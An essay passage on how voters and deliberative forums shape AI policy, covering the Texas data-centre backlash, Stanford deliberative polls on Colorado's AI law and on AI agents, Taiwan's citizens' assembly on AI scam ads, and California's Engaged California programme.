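The campaign against data centres shows how quickly politicians respond when voters can see a technology's effects. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, but he still lost to a Democrat who attacked him over the issue. Voters can see a data centre being built and blame it for higher electricity bills, but they can't see a model's ability to help design a pathogen.

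The researchers also found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats, after accounting for party, ideology and demographic traits. This is consistent with the issue having won Democrats votes, but doesn't prove it. Democrats were gaining for many other reasons, and people who already disliked the government may have disliked data centres partly because President Trump supported the centres.

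The public therefore seems to broadly support AI regulation but not consider it very urgent. This gives organised groups room to influence the details, particularly since even policies with 80% support became law less than half the time in Gilens and Page's study.

### When citizens have time to discuss AI

Most people answer a poll about AI without having studied the subject. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers the same questions without taking part in the discussions. If opinions change only among participants, the discussion probably caused the change.

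Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation on the proposals in Colorado's law against AI discrimination. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado group was so small that even perfectly random selection would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Seven months after the deliberation, Colorado's legislators replaced the law with a weaker one.

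Participants in another Stanford forum, on AI agents, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. But in discussion they were open to the riskier uses if people kept control, for example by approving an action before the agent completed it, according to Stanford FSI. A yes-or-no poll question about support for medical agents would have missed these conditions, which legislators need to know to write a rule.

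Taiwan is the clearest case of a government acting on such advice. Frazier (2026) interviewed Audrey Tang about these methods in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Tang was digital minister in March 2024, when about 450 randomly selected citizens discussed online scams, including advertisements with AI-generated celebrities. They supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and that July the legislature passed a law requiring it. The law came quickly, but only after the scams had cost people a lot of money. It was also a fairly easy case, like the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes.

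California is trying something similar with a state programme called Engaged California. After the 2025 Los Angeles fires, more than 900 people affected used it to compare 19 policy options and agree on a recovery plan. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece that supports the programme, credits the plan with influencing decisions on buried power lines and fire-resistant building. In May 2026 the state opened a survey on AI's economic effects to all residents, and it planned discussions among a randomly selected group for June. One of the choices was whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it. The programme only advises the government, and legislators would find advice to tax one of the state's richest industries much harder to follow than advice to bury power lines.
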